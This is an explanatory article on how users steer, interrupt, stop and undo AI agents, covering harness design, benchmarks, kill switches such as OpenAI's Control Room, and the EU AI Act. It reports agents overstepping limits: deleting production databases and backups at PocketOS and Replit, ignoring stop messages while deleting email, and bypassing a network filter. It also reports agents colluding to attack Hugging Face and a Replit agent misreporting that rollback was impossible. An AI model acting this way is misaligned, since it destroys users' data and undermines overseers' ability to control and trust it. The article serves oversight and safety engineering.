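Many products call it "steering" when a message joins the current turn and "queueing" when it waits for the next one, but their defaults differ. GitHub's toolkit for building software on its Copilot agent queues messages by default, and GitHub recommends steering only for corrections, according to its *steering and queueing*. The command-line version of Copilot has no queue and treats every message as steering, according to GitHub's *steer agents*.

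The coding agent Amp switched from queueing to steering so that the agent would act on feedback sooner. For users who find this too abrupt, Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* suggests writing "When done, then ..." instead of "Now, ...". Replit's coding agent also steers by default, but users can choose to queue a message. Replit's *message queue* explains that the agent works through the queue automatically only while the user has the project open in the editor, so a queued message may not run if the user leaves.

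Even a clearly labelled button can mislead users about when their message will take effect. In the forum post *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user of OpenAI's coding app expected "Steer" to change the response in progress, but reported that the message took effect only after the turn had finished. This is one person's observation, but it shows why users shouldn't assume that a message changes anything as soon as they send it.

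A correction can also arrive just as the agent's turn ends. GitHub's toolkit moves it to the front of the queue, where it starts a new turn. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents across cloud services and devices, describes a design in which unused steering messages never start a turn.

A user might send "make it 3 p.m. instead" just after the agent has paid for 2 p.m. tickets. The agent would start again with that message under GitHub's rule and might buy a second pair. Under the *Nexus* rule, nothing happens, and the user may believe that the change went through. The *Nexus* design reduces this risk by having the agent's program acknowledge each instruction it applies or rejects, so the user can treat a missing acknowledgement as a warning.

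### What the agent knows after an interrupt

After an interrupt, the agent depends on the harness's record to know which actions took effect. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a harness that developers can build into other programs. If the user interrupts after the model has requested actions but before they start, this harness adds a cancellation note for each one. It also keeps the user's refusals in the history permanently. Without such a record, the agent could easily request the same action again.

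*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists ways the record can go wrong. The harness may report to the model that a call did not run when it did. A command may also keep running under an identifier the model never received, so the model cannot refer to it. Joshi's own harness met 11 of the paper's 30 requirements, failed 14 and was not tested on the other five, so these faults are probably not rare.

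An agent can safely read a web page twice, but if it wrongly believes a payment failed, it may pay again. If the harness interrupted a payment, the accurate entry is "result unknown", and the agent should look for an order confirmation before it tries again.

### Changing the seller when the basket is full

If the message about the reseller reaches the agent before it pays, the agent has to work out which parts of the task the new instruction affects.

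| | In the museum task |
|---|---|
| **Keep** | Saturday afternoon, two tickets, the spending limit and the buyer's details |
| **Change** | The seller, along with the price and available times, which the agent must look up again |
| **Undo** | The reseller's basket, any saved card details, and any account or newsletter subscription created along the way |

The agent should also treat the instruction as a rule for the rest of the task. If the museum's site has sold out, the agent should ask the user what to do rather than return to the reseller. The user may prefer a reseller to no visit, so it makes sense to empty the reseller's basket last.

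The agent can react too little or too much to the user's message. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests a related problem, in which results from helper agents arrive while the main agent is working. It distinguishes two mistakes, ignoring a result that invalidates earlier work and redoing work that the result doesn't affect. In the museum task, the first mistake would be paying the reseller, and the second would be asking again which day the user wants. To prevent the second, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends adding a phrase such as "no need to restart" to the message.

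Afterwards, the agent could report:

"I hadn't paid the reseller. The museum's own site has two tickets for Saturday at 3 p.m. for $60, and I've put them in the basket. I've emptied the reseller's basket, but the reseller still has your email address, which I had already submitted. Shall I pay the museum?"

This tells the user what happened before the message arrived, what has changed and what the agent couldn't undo.

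### Web agents and changed requests

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents follow changes like this. They started with 165 tasks on test websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. A language model rewrote each request so that something in it was missing, wrong or unnecessary, then wrote a later message correcting it.

The researchers first ran the agent on the faulty request alone. They then replayed the first 60% of its steps, inserted the message and let the agent continue. Readers can calculate the results below from the paper's counts of successful and failed runs.

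| What the message did | Claude Opus 4.5 without the message | Claude Opus 4.5 with it | Five other models with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a missing detail | 13% | 55% | 22% to 44% |
| Corrected a wrong detail | 2% | 54% | 18% to 41% |
| Removed an unnecessary condition | 30% | 52% | 19% to 39% |

(Two captions in the paper's appendix swap success and failure. The figures here follow the definitions in the main text, which match its graphs.)

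The message clearly helped, but even the best model failed almost half the time. No agent in the comparison received the complete request at the start, so the results don't show how many failures were caused by changing the request and how many by the difficulty of the tasks. The models also date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. Each message was supposed to be necessary, but Opus solved 50 of the 165 tasks in the last row without it.

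An agent can acknowledge a new instruction but still follow its old plan if it doesn't update what is already on the website. In one pair of runs, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the route before answering.

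The researchers also tested requests with three faults, which the user corrected in three separate messages. Opus succeeded in 42% of these tasks, at least ten percentage points below its results with one correction. Four of the six models did worse with three corrections than with one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well. The requests with three corrections also started with more faults, so the result is only weak evidence for sending several changes together.

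Zou and colleagues also conclude that weaker models adapt worse to late messages, but the evidence is doubtful. The paper lists identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four points tested, and the results for Haiku are about ten percentage points lower than in the paper's other tables. Opus succeeded 47% of the time when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. In Gulati and colleagues' tool-use tasks, by contrast, late information about the goal hardly helped. How late a user can usefully redirect an agent therefore seems to depend on the task.

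### Models interrupted while reasoning

A message could also reach a model in the middle of its reasoning, before it has settled on an action. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this with mathematics and programming problems. They stopped open models such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B partway through their reasoning and inserted an update. In one problem, the update changed the lowest score a jury could give from 0 to 1.

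Performance fell by up to 60% when the update came late. The researchers attribute about 80% of the errors after updates to what they call self-doubt, in which the model detects a conflict between the update and the original problem, treats the update as suspect and continues with the old version.

After the update, the researchers added a statement, written as if the model had produced it, that the update had been verified as coming from the user. This eliminated the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on the harder mathematics and programming tasks. A harness could add the same statement after real messages from the user, but it must not do so after text from a web page, because that would make a malicious instruction more convincing.

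Asking a model to hurry can also make its answers worse. On harder problems, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately after being asked to answer faster, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

These experiments used no tools or websites, and most of the models were small. The researchers couldn't run the same test on commercial models because those models' programming interfaces don't let anyone insert text into ongoing reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence of why a model might keep following an old instruction than of how often current agents do so.

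### Corrections between turns

Users rarely switch a coding agent to a completely different goal. Baumann and colleagues classified users as changing goals midway in 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of other sessions. Users much more often correct the agent while keeping the same goal.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such sessions. It turns 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks for new agents, with a language model playing the original user. The simulated user can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, ask the agent to check something or stay silent. The benchmark measures whether the final code meets the user's requirements and how much correction the agent needed. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed less correction.

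The simulated user can respond only after the agent has completed a turn, so the benchmark tests pushback but not interruption. This is a reasonable place to start, because pushback is far more common than interruption in SWE-chat. But if an agent goes wrong early in a long turn, the simulated user can't correct it until the turn ends, so the benchmark can't show whether steering between tool calls saves more work than queueing.

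The simulated user may also be too passive. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 sessions with different simulated users. With the SWE-Together design, 96% of replays contained at least one turn in which the user just accepted the agent's work or told it to carry on, compared with 6% for the paper's own design. This happened mostly when the new agent did something that the recorded user had never responded to. A low correction count may therefore mean that the simulated user had nothing suitable to say. The exact gap is uncertain because Kim and colleagues were testing a competing method and used a language model to label the replies. Their simulated user can't interrupt during a turn either.

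### Taking over a browser

Some corrections are easier to make than to describe, and the user can then simply take over the mouse.

The user and the agent shouldn't control the same page at once. If the user is typing a date while the agent clicks "next", the website may receive an incomplete form. To make a takeover safe, the harness should first finish or cancel the agent's current action and block further ones. The interface should then show clearly that the user has control.

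The harness also determines what the agent can see during the takeover.

| What the agent sees | What it learns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every page and every user action | Exactly what the user did | Passwords and card numbers enter its record |
| Only the page at the handback | The current state of that page | It misses changes on other pages |
| The page at the handback and a note from the user | The current state and the changes the user mentions | The user forgets to mention something |

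Claude Code has a simple version of the first option for shell commands. If the user types an exclamation mark before a command, the harness runs it without going through Claude, then adds the command and its output to the conversation so Claude can see what the user did. These commands usually run outside the sandbox that limits what the agent's own commands can reach, so the user can change things that the agent couldn't.

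When a user hands a browser back to an agent, a fresh screenshot often doesn't show everything the user changed. For example, a user might change the date from Sunday to Saturday, remove a donation that the site had added and continue to the payment page, which shows a total of $60 but no date. If the agent's plan still has Sunday as the date, the agent may go back and undo the user's correction.

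A careful handback would take four steps:

1. The user tells the agent what changed and what it must leave alone, for example: "I chose Saturday and removed the donation. Don't change either."
2. The harness gives the agent a new view of the page. If the page doesn't show something the agent needs to know, the agent checks the order summary.
3. The agent says what it now believes and what it will do next, such as "Two tickets for Saturday, $60. I'll fill in your address and stop before paying."
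4. The user confirms or corrects this, and the harness returns control.

For a small change, the user may reasonably skip the last two steps. They matter more when the next action can't be undone.

A takeover can also give the agent more power. If the user signs in or enters a card number and then hands the browser back, the agent may be able to use that account or card. The user should say whether the agent is allowed to do this, and a permission prompt before payment is still worthwhile.

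The CowCorpus measures count handbacks, not whether the agent later undid the user's work, so they can't show which handback design works best.

### Redirecting or restarting

Pausing, redirecting, taking over and restarting have different costs.

| | User's effort | Lost work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | One key or click | Usually none, unless a basket or login expires | A background process continues |
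| Redirect | One message | Work that depended on the old instruction | The agent returns to the old plan |
| Takeover | The user performs the steps | Usually little | The agent reverses the user's changes after the handback |
| Restart | A new, complete request and some cleaning up | Anything the new run can't reuse | The new run doesn't know what the old one left behind |

Pausing the agent is usually a good first response because it gives the user time to decide what to do next. Redirecting it works well when the change is clear and leaves most of the work valid, such as switching to a different seller. Taking over is better when the user can do the difficult step in a few seconds.

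One reason to restart an agent rather than correct it is that its old request, plans and mistakes remain in its record after a correction and may continue to influence it. This fits the experience of the developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews who preferred to start again. GitHub also warns that several quick corrections can make an agent's work worse, and suggests restarting after a major change of direction. Neither the developer's experience nor GitHub's advice measures whether restarting works better than correcting.

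The experiments on reasoning models give some indirect evidence about whether to restart a model or let it continue after an update. If a user interrupts a model 90% of the way through its reasoning and makes it start again, the total reasoning comes to about 190% of the original amount. When GPT-OSS continued instead, and was told that the user had verified the update, it never needed more than 110% on the programming problems. But on the hardest mathematics problems, models that continued after an update were less accurate than models that had reasoned without interruption, so a restart might have given a better answer.

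For a user, restarting is worthwhile when:

*p × L > w*

Here *p* is how much more likely an error is after a redirect than after a restart, *L* is the time the user would lose to the error, and *w* is the extra time a restart takes. Suppose a restart would take 6 extra minutes and the user would lose 30 minutes to an error. If redirecting raises the chance of an error by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so the user should redirect. If it raises the chance by 30 points, the expected loss is 9 minutes and restarting is better. A user who has already corrected the same mistake twice has good reason to assume a higher *p*.

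Restarting an agent clears the conversation but doesn't undo what the agent did on websites. A new run might find two tickets in the reseller's basket and assume they belong to its own plan. Before restarting, the user can ask the old agent to list what it has done, what it has left open and what the new run shouldn't repeat. The user then corrects the list and adds it to the new request. This keeps useful results without carrying over all the old reasoning. The user should still check anything important on the website itself, since an agent that went wrong may also describe its work wrongly.

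## Stopping an agent and undoing its work

An agent's old run has to end before the user restarts the agent or gives up on it. A stop button usually halts the conversation, but the agent may already have started tasks that can continue without it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools.

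### What a stop has to reach

Suppose the user presses stop after the museum agent has started a script that checks every minute for cheaper tickets. The agent has also scheduled a ticket purchase for eight the next morning, in case the price drops, and asked a helper agent to book a train. It is still logged in to the user's museum account, which has a saved card.

| Part | What it does | What can continue if the stop misses it |
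|---|---|---|
| Model output | Chooses the next action | New tool calls |
| Harness | Runs the tool calls | Calls the model has already requested |
| Running commands | Work without the model once they have started | The price script |
| Helper agents | Use their own model output and tools | The train booking |
| Scheduled jobs | Start later, often on another computer | Tomorrow's purchase |
| Credentials | Give access to accounts through passwords, keys and logins | Anything above that still needs the account or card |

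Halting the model prevents new decisions, but a price script already running on a laptop can continue without them. Shutting down the laptop stops the script, but doesn't cancel a purchase scheduled on a server.

Users can't tell from a button's label alone exactly what it will stop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel*, a guide to its testing software, lists several commands that a user might loosely call "stop". "Cancel" ends a running task. "Drain" starts nothing new and lets the work in progress finish. "Pause" also starts nothing new, but it holds the work in progress only if the user adds "now" to the command. Someone who presses "pause" on a browser agent probably expects it to hold the work in progress too.

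Ordinary job software behaves in a similar way. According to Payload's *Jobs*, the manual for a system that runs background work for websites, cancelling a running job lets the current task finish, because the system checks for cancellation only between tasks. If the current task is "pay for the tickets", the payment still goes through. Killing the program that runs the job may not stop it for good either, because Payload treats this as a crash, and after a while another program can pick up the job and run it again.

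Most of the other parts need credentials. A price script that can no longer log in, for example, can't buy anything. But if the agent uses the user's own login, revoking it locks the user out too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions only for its task and credentials that expire. If a login lasts 15 minutes and nothing can renew it, a forgotten script can use it for at most 15 minutes.

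It makes sense to halt the harness first, because an agent that is still running when its access is revoked might respond to a failed login by looking for another way in. The user can then revoke the agent's access, end its commands and helpers, and cancel anything it has scheduled. Afterwards, the user still has to check the order history for payments that went through.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

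Sometimes there is no time to intervene. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The database held the live data that the company's customers depended on. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, said that a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups in nine seconds. These details come from Crane, who was in dispute with the companies involved and had contacted lawyers.

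The attentive museum user needed 32 seconds to halt the agent, so with a time budget of 9 seconds they would have been 23 seconds too late. A very quick user might notice the call in 3 seconds, take 5 to understand that it affects live data and press a key in 1. That uses all 9 seconds and leaves the harness no time to halt the agent.

Even this calculation overstates the user's chance to intervene, because it assumes that the user could have interrupted at any point in the nine seconds. A user watching the trace can stop a single call only between its appearance there and its arrival at the provider, which is probably well under a second with auto-approve on. After that, halting the agent on the user's computer does not stop a deletion under way on Railway's servers.

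If Crane's account is right, no user could have prevented the deletion by watching the agent. The protection had to be in place before the call. The agent's credentials could have lacked permission to delete databases, or the harness could have held the call for approval. Railway could also have delayed the deletion, giving the user 24 hours to stop it instead of nine seconds. Requiring approval is the weakest of these protections, since people often approve dangerous commands.

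### A written freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Hindustan Times' *Scary AI incident* reports that he complained the agent deleted his database even though he had already told it, in a file, to make "no more changes without explicit permission". He also said it hid what it had done and lied about it.

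Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He called this unacceptable and acknowledged Lemkin's complaint about the "code freeze". His statement doesn't confirm that the agent lied or that it "panicked", which was the agent's own explanation. A model can produce such an explanation without any reliable record of why it acted, so the explanation is poor evidence of the cause.

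The freeze failed because it was only text in a file. Such text can make a model less likely to choose an action, but it doesn't change which commands the harness will run or the database will accept. If Lemkin's agent had held read-only credentials for the live data, its commands to change that data would have failed however the model interpreted the instruction.

Replit's remedies followed this logic by restricting what the agent could do. The company began separating development data from production data automatically, so that an agent working on an app would no longer touch the live records. It also said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat but not change code. A firmer warning in the same file would again have relied on the model to obey it.

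### Stop messages from a phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. She had asked it to suggest what to delete or archive and to wait for her to confirm. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and stopped it there.

Press reports that she couldn't stop the agent remotely are based on these posts and the screenshots she published with them. The posts and screenshots are good evidence that she sent messages telling the agent to stop and that it carried on. They are weaker evidence of why it carried on, and they don't show that nobody can stop OpenClaw from a phone. OpenClaw has a stop command that the harness carries out itself, but the harness normally passes ordinary sentences to the model. If it treated her messages as ordinary ones, they would have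 waited like any other correction while the deletions continued.

Yue thought the instruction to wait for confirmation was lost when the harness shortened the conversation to fit the model's limits. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to do this. This plausibly explains why the deletions began, but not why her later messages failed to stop them.

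A stop button on the phone could have avoided the second problem if it sent the request straight to the harness. The app should also show "stopping" when the phone has sent the request, and "stopped, 212 messages deleted, no commands running" once the agent has stopped, so that the user knows they don't need to run to the computer. If the phone can't reach the harness, the app should show that immediately, because the agent keeps deleting email while the user retypes the message.

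### Cutting off the model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a stop that works one layer down, on the servers that run the company's models. Control Room tracks the jobs that use models in OpenAI's research, such as training runs and evaluations. It stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the steps.

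1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. If the job involves an agent, it must also be linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Each time the job needs model output, it sends this ID to the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
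4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the ID. A person can do the same.
5. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

The 35 seconds come from a cache, which stores Control Room's recent responses so that the engines don't have to check every request with it. An engine can therefore keep acting on a stored approval for a short while after the job has lost its permission. OpenAI says that 35 seconds is the maximum and that it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

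OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write their own code for each job and change it constantly, while the company has only a few engines. A bug in one experiment therefore can't disable the stop. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every research request until it is working again. This design, which engineers call fail-closed, is safer than letting jobs continue unchecked, but it means a fault in one service can stop a large part of the company's research.

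CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running after the controlled system stops giving it model output. A script that a model has already written and launched could therefore continue to copy files or send requests. In principle, it could even use another company's model. Stopping these activities requires the other controls, such as ending processes and blocking the network.

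The delay is also measured only from the decision to stop the agent. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* describes a September incident in which an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI's staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to shut down the experiment. Control Room could shorten the technical part of that delay to 35 seconds, but not any time people spent working out whether the alert was real.

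OpenAI had already tried to limit the time people spend checking an alert. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) tells teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If an alert took 15 minutes to arrive, the team used its full 30 minutes and Control Room took its maximum time, the agent would stop receiving model output after about 46 minutes. For the most serious alerts, according to Clubic, OpenAI lets the monitoring model stop the job without waiting for a person. This removes the 30-minute check, but a false alarm can then halt good work.

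Thirty-five seconds is fast for an organisation running thousands of jobs, and a great improvement on two and a half hours. But an agent could still complete a deletion like the one at PocketOS in just over a quarter of those 35 seconds. Control Room is better suited to stopping an agent that misbehaves for minutes or hours, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did.

All these figures come from OpenAI. No outside organisation has published a test of Control Room, and OpenAI hasn't reported how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. OpenAI's announcement refers to every research workload, but Clubic reports that Control Room initially covered only experiments on the most advanced models, with the rest to follow within days. It doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI has separate systems for publicly available models,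 which can take a whole model offline.

### What undo restores

Once the agent has stopped, the user can start to repair what it did. The order matters because a clean-up script still running in the background may delete a file again as soon as the user restores it.

Products call several kinds of protection "undo", and some of these keep mistakes from reaching the real data.

| Method | How it works | What it doesn't cover |
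|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Returns a whole system to its state at one moment | Good changes made since then, which it erases |
| Version history | Returns one file or record to an earlier version | Other files that the agent changed to match |
| Staged changes | Keep the agent's work in a draft until someone applies it | Mistakes that the reviewer doesn't notice |
| Delayed sending | Holds a message or order for a set time, during which the user can cancel it | Anything the user notices after that |
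| Separate test data | Lets the agent work on a copy | An agent that also has access to the real data |

Snapshots are the least selective of these methods. Suppose a rental company takes a snapshot at midnight, an agent deletes 50 bookings at 10 a.m., and the staff notice at 4 p.m., by which time customers have made 96 new bookings. Restoring the snapshot would bring back the 50 deleted bookings but erase the 96 new ones. It is usually better to restore the snapshot to a separate copy and move only the 50 missing bookings back. This takes longer and requires knowing which bookings the agent deleted, so any undo system needs a good log of the agent's actions.

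Version history avoids most of that loss because it works on one item at a time. But an agent's changes often depend on each other. If a coding agent renames a function in one file and updates 20 other files to use the new name, restoring only the first file breaks the program. Developers group related changes so that they can reverse them all at once. Few mailboxes or calendars offer anything comparable, so users may have to reverse an agent's changes one message or event at a time.

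With staged changes, an agent edits a draft, such as a new price list, and customers keep seeing the old version until someone publishes the draft. If the draft is bad, the user can discard it and has nothing to repair. However, someone has to review every change, and people miss many errors in reviews.

The usefulness of delayed sending depends on how quickly the user notices a problem. The museum user who was reading email in another tab needed 52 seconds in all, so a 30-second delay would have been too short, but two minutes would have been enough. Most orders can wait that long, though perhaps not an order for the last two tickets to a popular show.

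Using test data is the easiest protection for work that doesn't need to be live. If an agent deletes a copy of the customer database, only a few minutes are lost. The agent's credentials also have to be limited to the copy, because an agent told to use the copy can still damage the original if it can log in to it.

### Keeping the undo out of the agent's reach

A backup helps only if the agent can't destroy it. According to Crane, the call that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backups. A company can avoid this by keeping a copy with another provider, or under an account that the agent's credentials can't reach. The original provider may have further copies that the customer can't see, but the customer can't count on that.

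In the Replit case, Masad wrote that the company had backups and could restore a project's entire state with one click. Lemkin posted that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he would have had to rebuild the lost work by hand. An agent's statement about whether its work can be undone may be wrong, like any other claim in its final message, so the user should check it against the product's own controls.

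Practicing a restore from backup before an emergency is also worthwhile. A company that has never tried one may find out only during an emergency that its backup lacks a table or takes nine hours to load.

### Messages, payments and disclosures

Undo works best when the user controls every copy of what the agent changed. Once a message, payment or private detail has reached someone else, fixing a mistake usually requires that person's help.

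A refund is a second payment in the other direction, and the museum may refuse it, charge a fee or take a week. Some messaging apps let the sender delete a message from the recipient's phone, but the recipient may have already read it or taken a screenshot. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that their rental is cancelled, the customer may book another car before the correction arrives. The company can apologise and explain, but it can't undo the first message's effect on the customer.

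Some disclosures are easier to undo than others. If an agent publishes a password, the user can make it useless by changing it, but this works only if nobody has used it in the meantime. A user can't change a home address or a medical diagnosis like this. The agent can still delete the post so that fewer people see it, which is worth doing, but everyone who has already read it knows the information.

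Restoring the data also doesn't undo harm that happened while it was gone. Crane told Live Science that some of PocketOS's customers couldn't find the records of people who were arriving to collect their cars. Even a perfect restoration that evening would have come too late for the people who had waited at the counter that morning.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets the most detailed legal requirements on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output.

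Two of the requirements directly concern stopping an agent. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A button that freezes a database transfer halfway might not meet this requirement. The system must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that warning overseers about this bias wouldn't stop them from missing errors, so this requirement may offer limited protection.

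Whether Article 14 applies depends on what a system is for, and acting on its own doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. The high-risk category includes AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, migration and justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that buys museum tickets would not. The agents in the PocketOS, Replit and OpenClaw cases probably wouldn't be either, because tidying a mailbox and writing rental software are not listed purposes. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, the work Control Room covers.

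Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of this applies to most of these systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. The deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

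Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Neither bill had become law when IT Brew reported on them in the autumn.

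Critics doubt that such a switch could reach every system. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, compares a universal switch to shutting down the whole internet. A developer can withhold output from models on its own servers, as OpenAI does, but it can't halt a copy of a published model running on someone else's computer. The House bill requires only that developers be able to halt their own systems, which is more realistic for models that run only on the developer's servers.

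### A stop button and an emergency shutdown

Debates about kill switches often run together two controls with different purposes.

| | User's stop button | Organisation's emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The person who gave the agent its task | Security staff or an automatic monitor |
| What it should halt | One run and everything that run started | Many agents, perhaps all of them |
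| Typical reason | A wrong date or a change of mind | An attack, or agents outside their permitted systems |
| Main methods | Halt the harness, end commands, cancel scheduled jobs | Refuse model output, revoke credentials, cut the network |
| Cost of a false alarm | A few minutes | Interrupted services that other people depend on |

Stopping an agent unnecessarily causes the user so little trouble that the stop button should need no confirmation or explanation. An emergency shutdown needs more planning because it may take down a hospital's scheduling or a shop's payments along with the faulty agent. IT Brew raises the question of who has the authority to order a shutdown when a company runs an agent inside another company's software. The vendor can halt the model, and the customer can revoke the agent's access to its systems. They should agree in advance on who does what, because otherwise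 each may wait for the other to act.

An organisation also needs to know which agents it has. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises keeping an inventory and dividing agents into small groups, each with its own identity, so that staff can cut off one group without halting the rest. Similarly, OpenAI continuously searches its infrastructure for inference engines started without Control Room, whether by mistake or on purpose.

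Homeland Security Newswire recommends testing all this in a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. The drill should cover groups of agents as well as single ones. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed what they could do together.

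A realistic drill would give the test agents harmless versions of everything a stop can miss, such as a script that writes the time to a file every minute, a helper agent and a job scheduled for the next morning. After the stop, the staff would check that the file has stopped growing and that the helper's login no longer works. They would also have to check the next morning whether the job ran.
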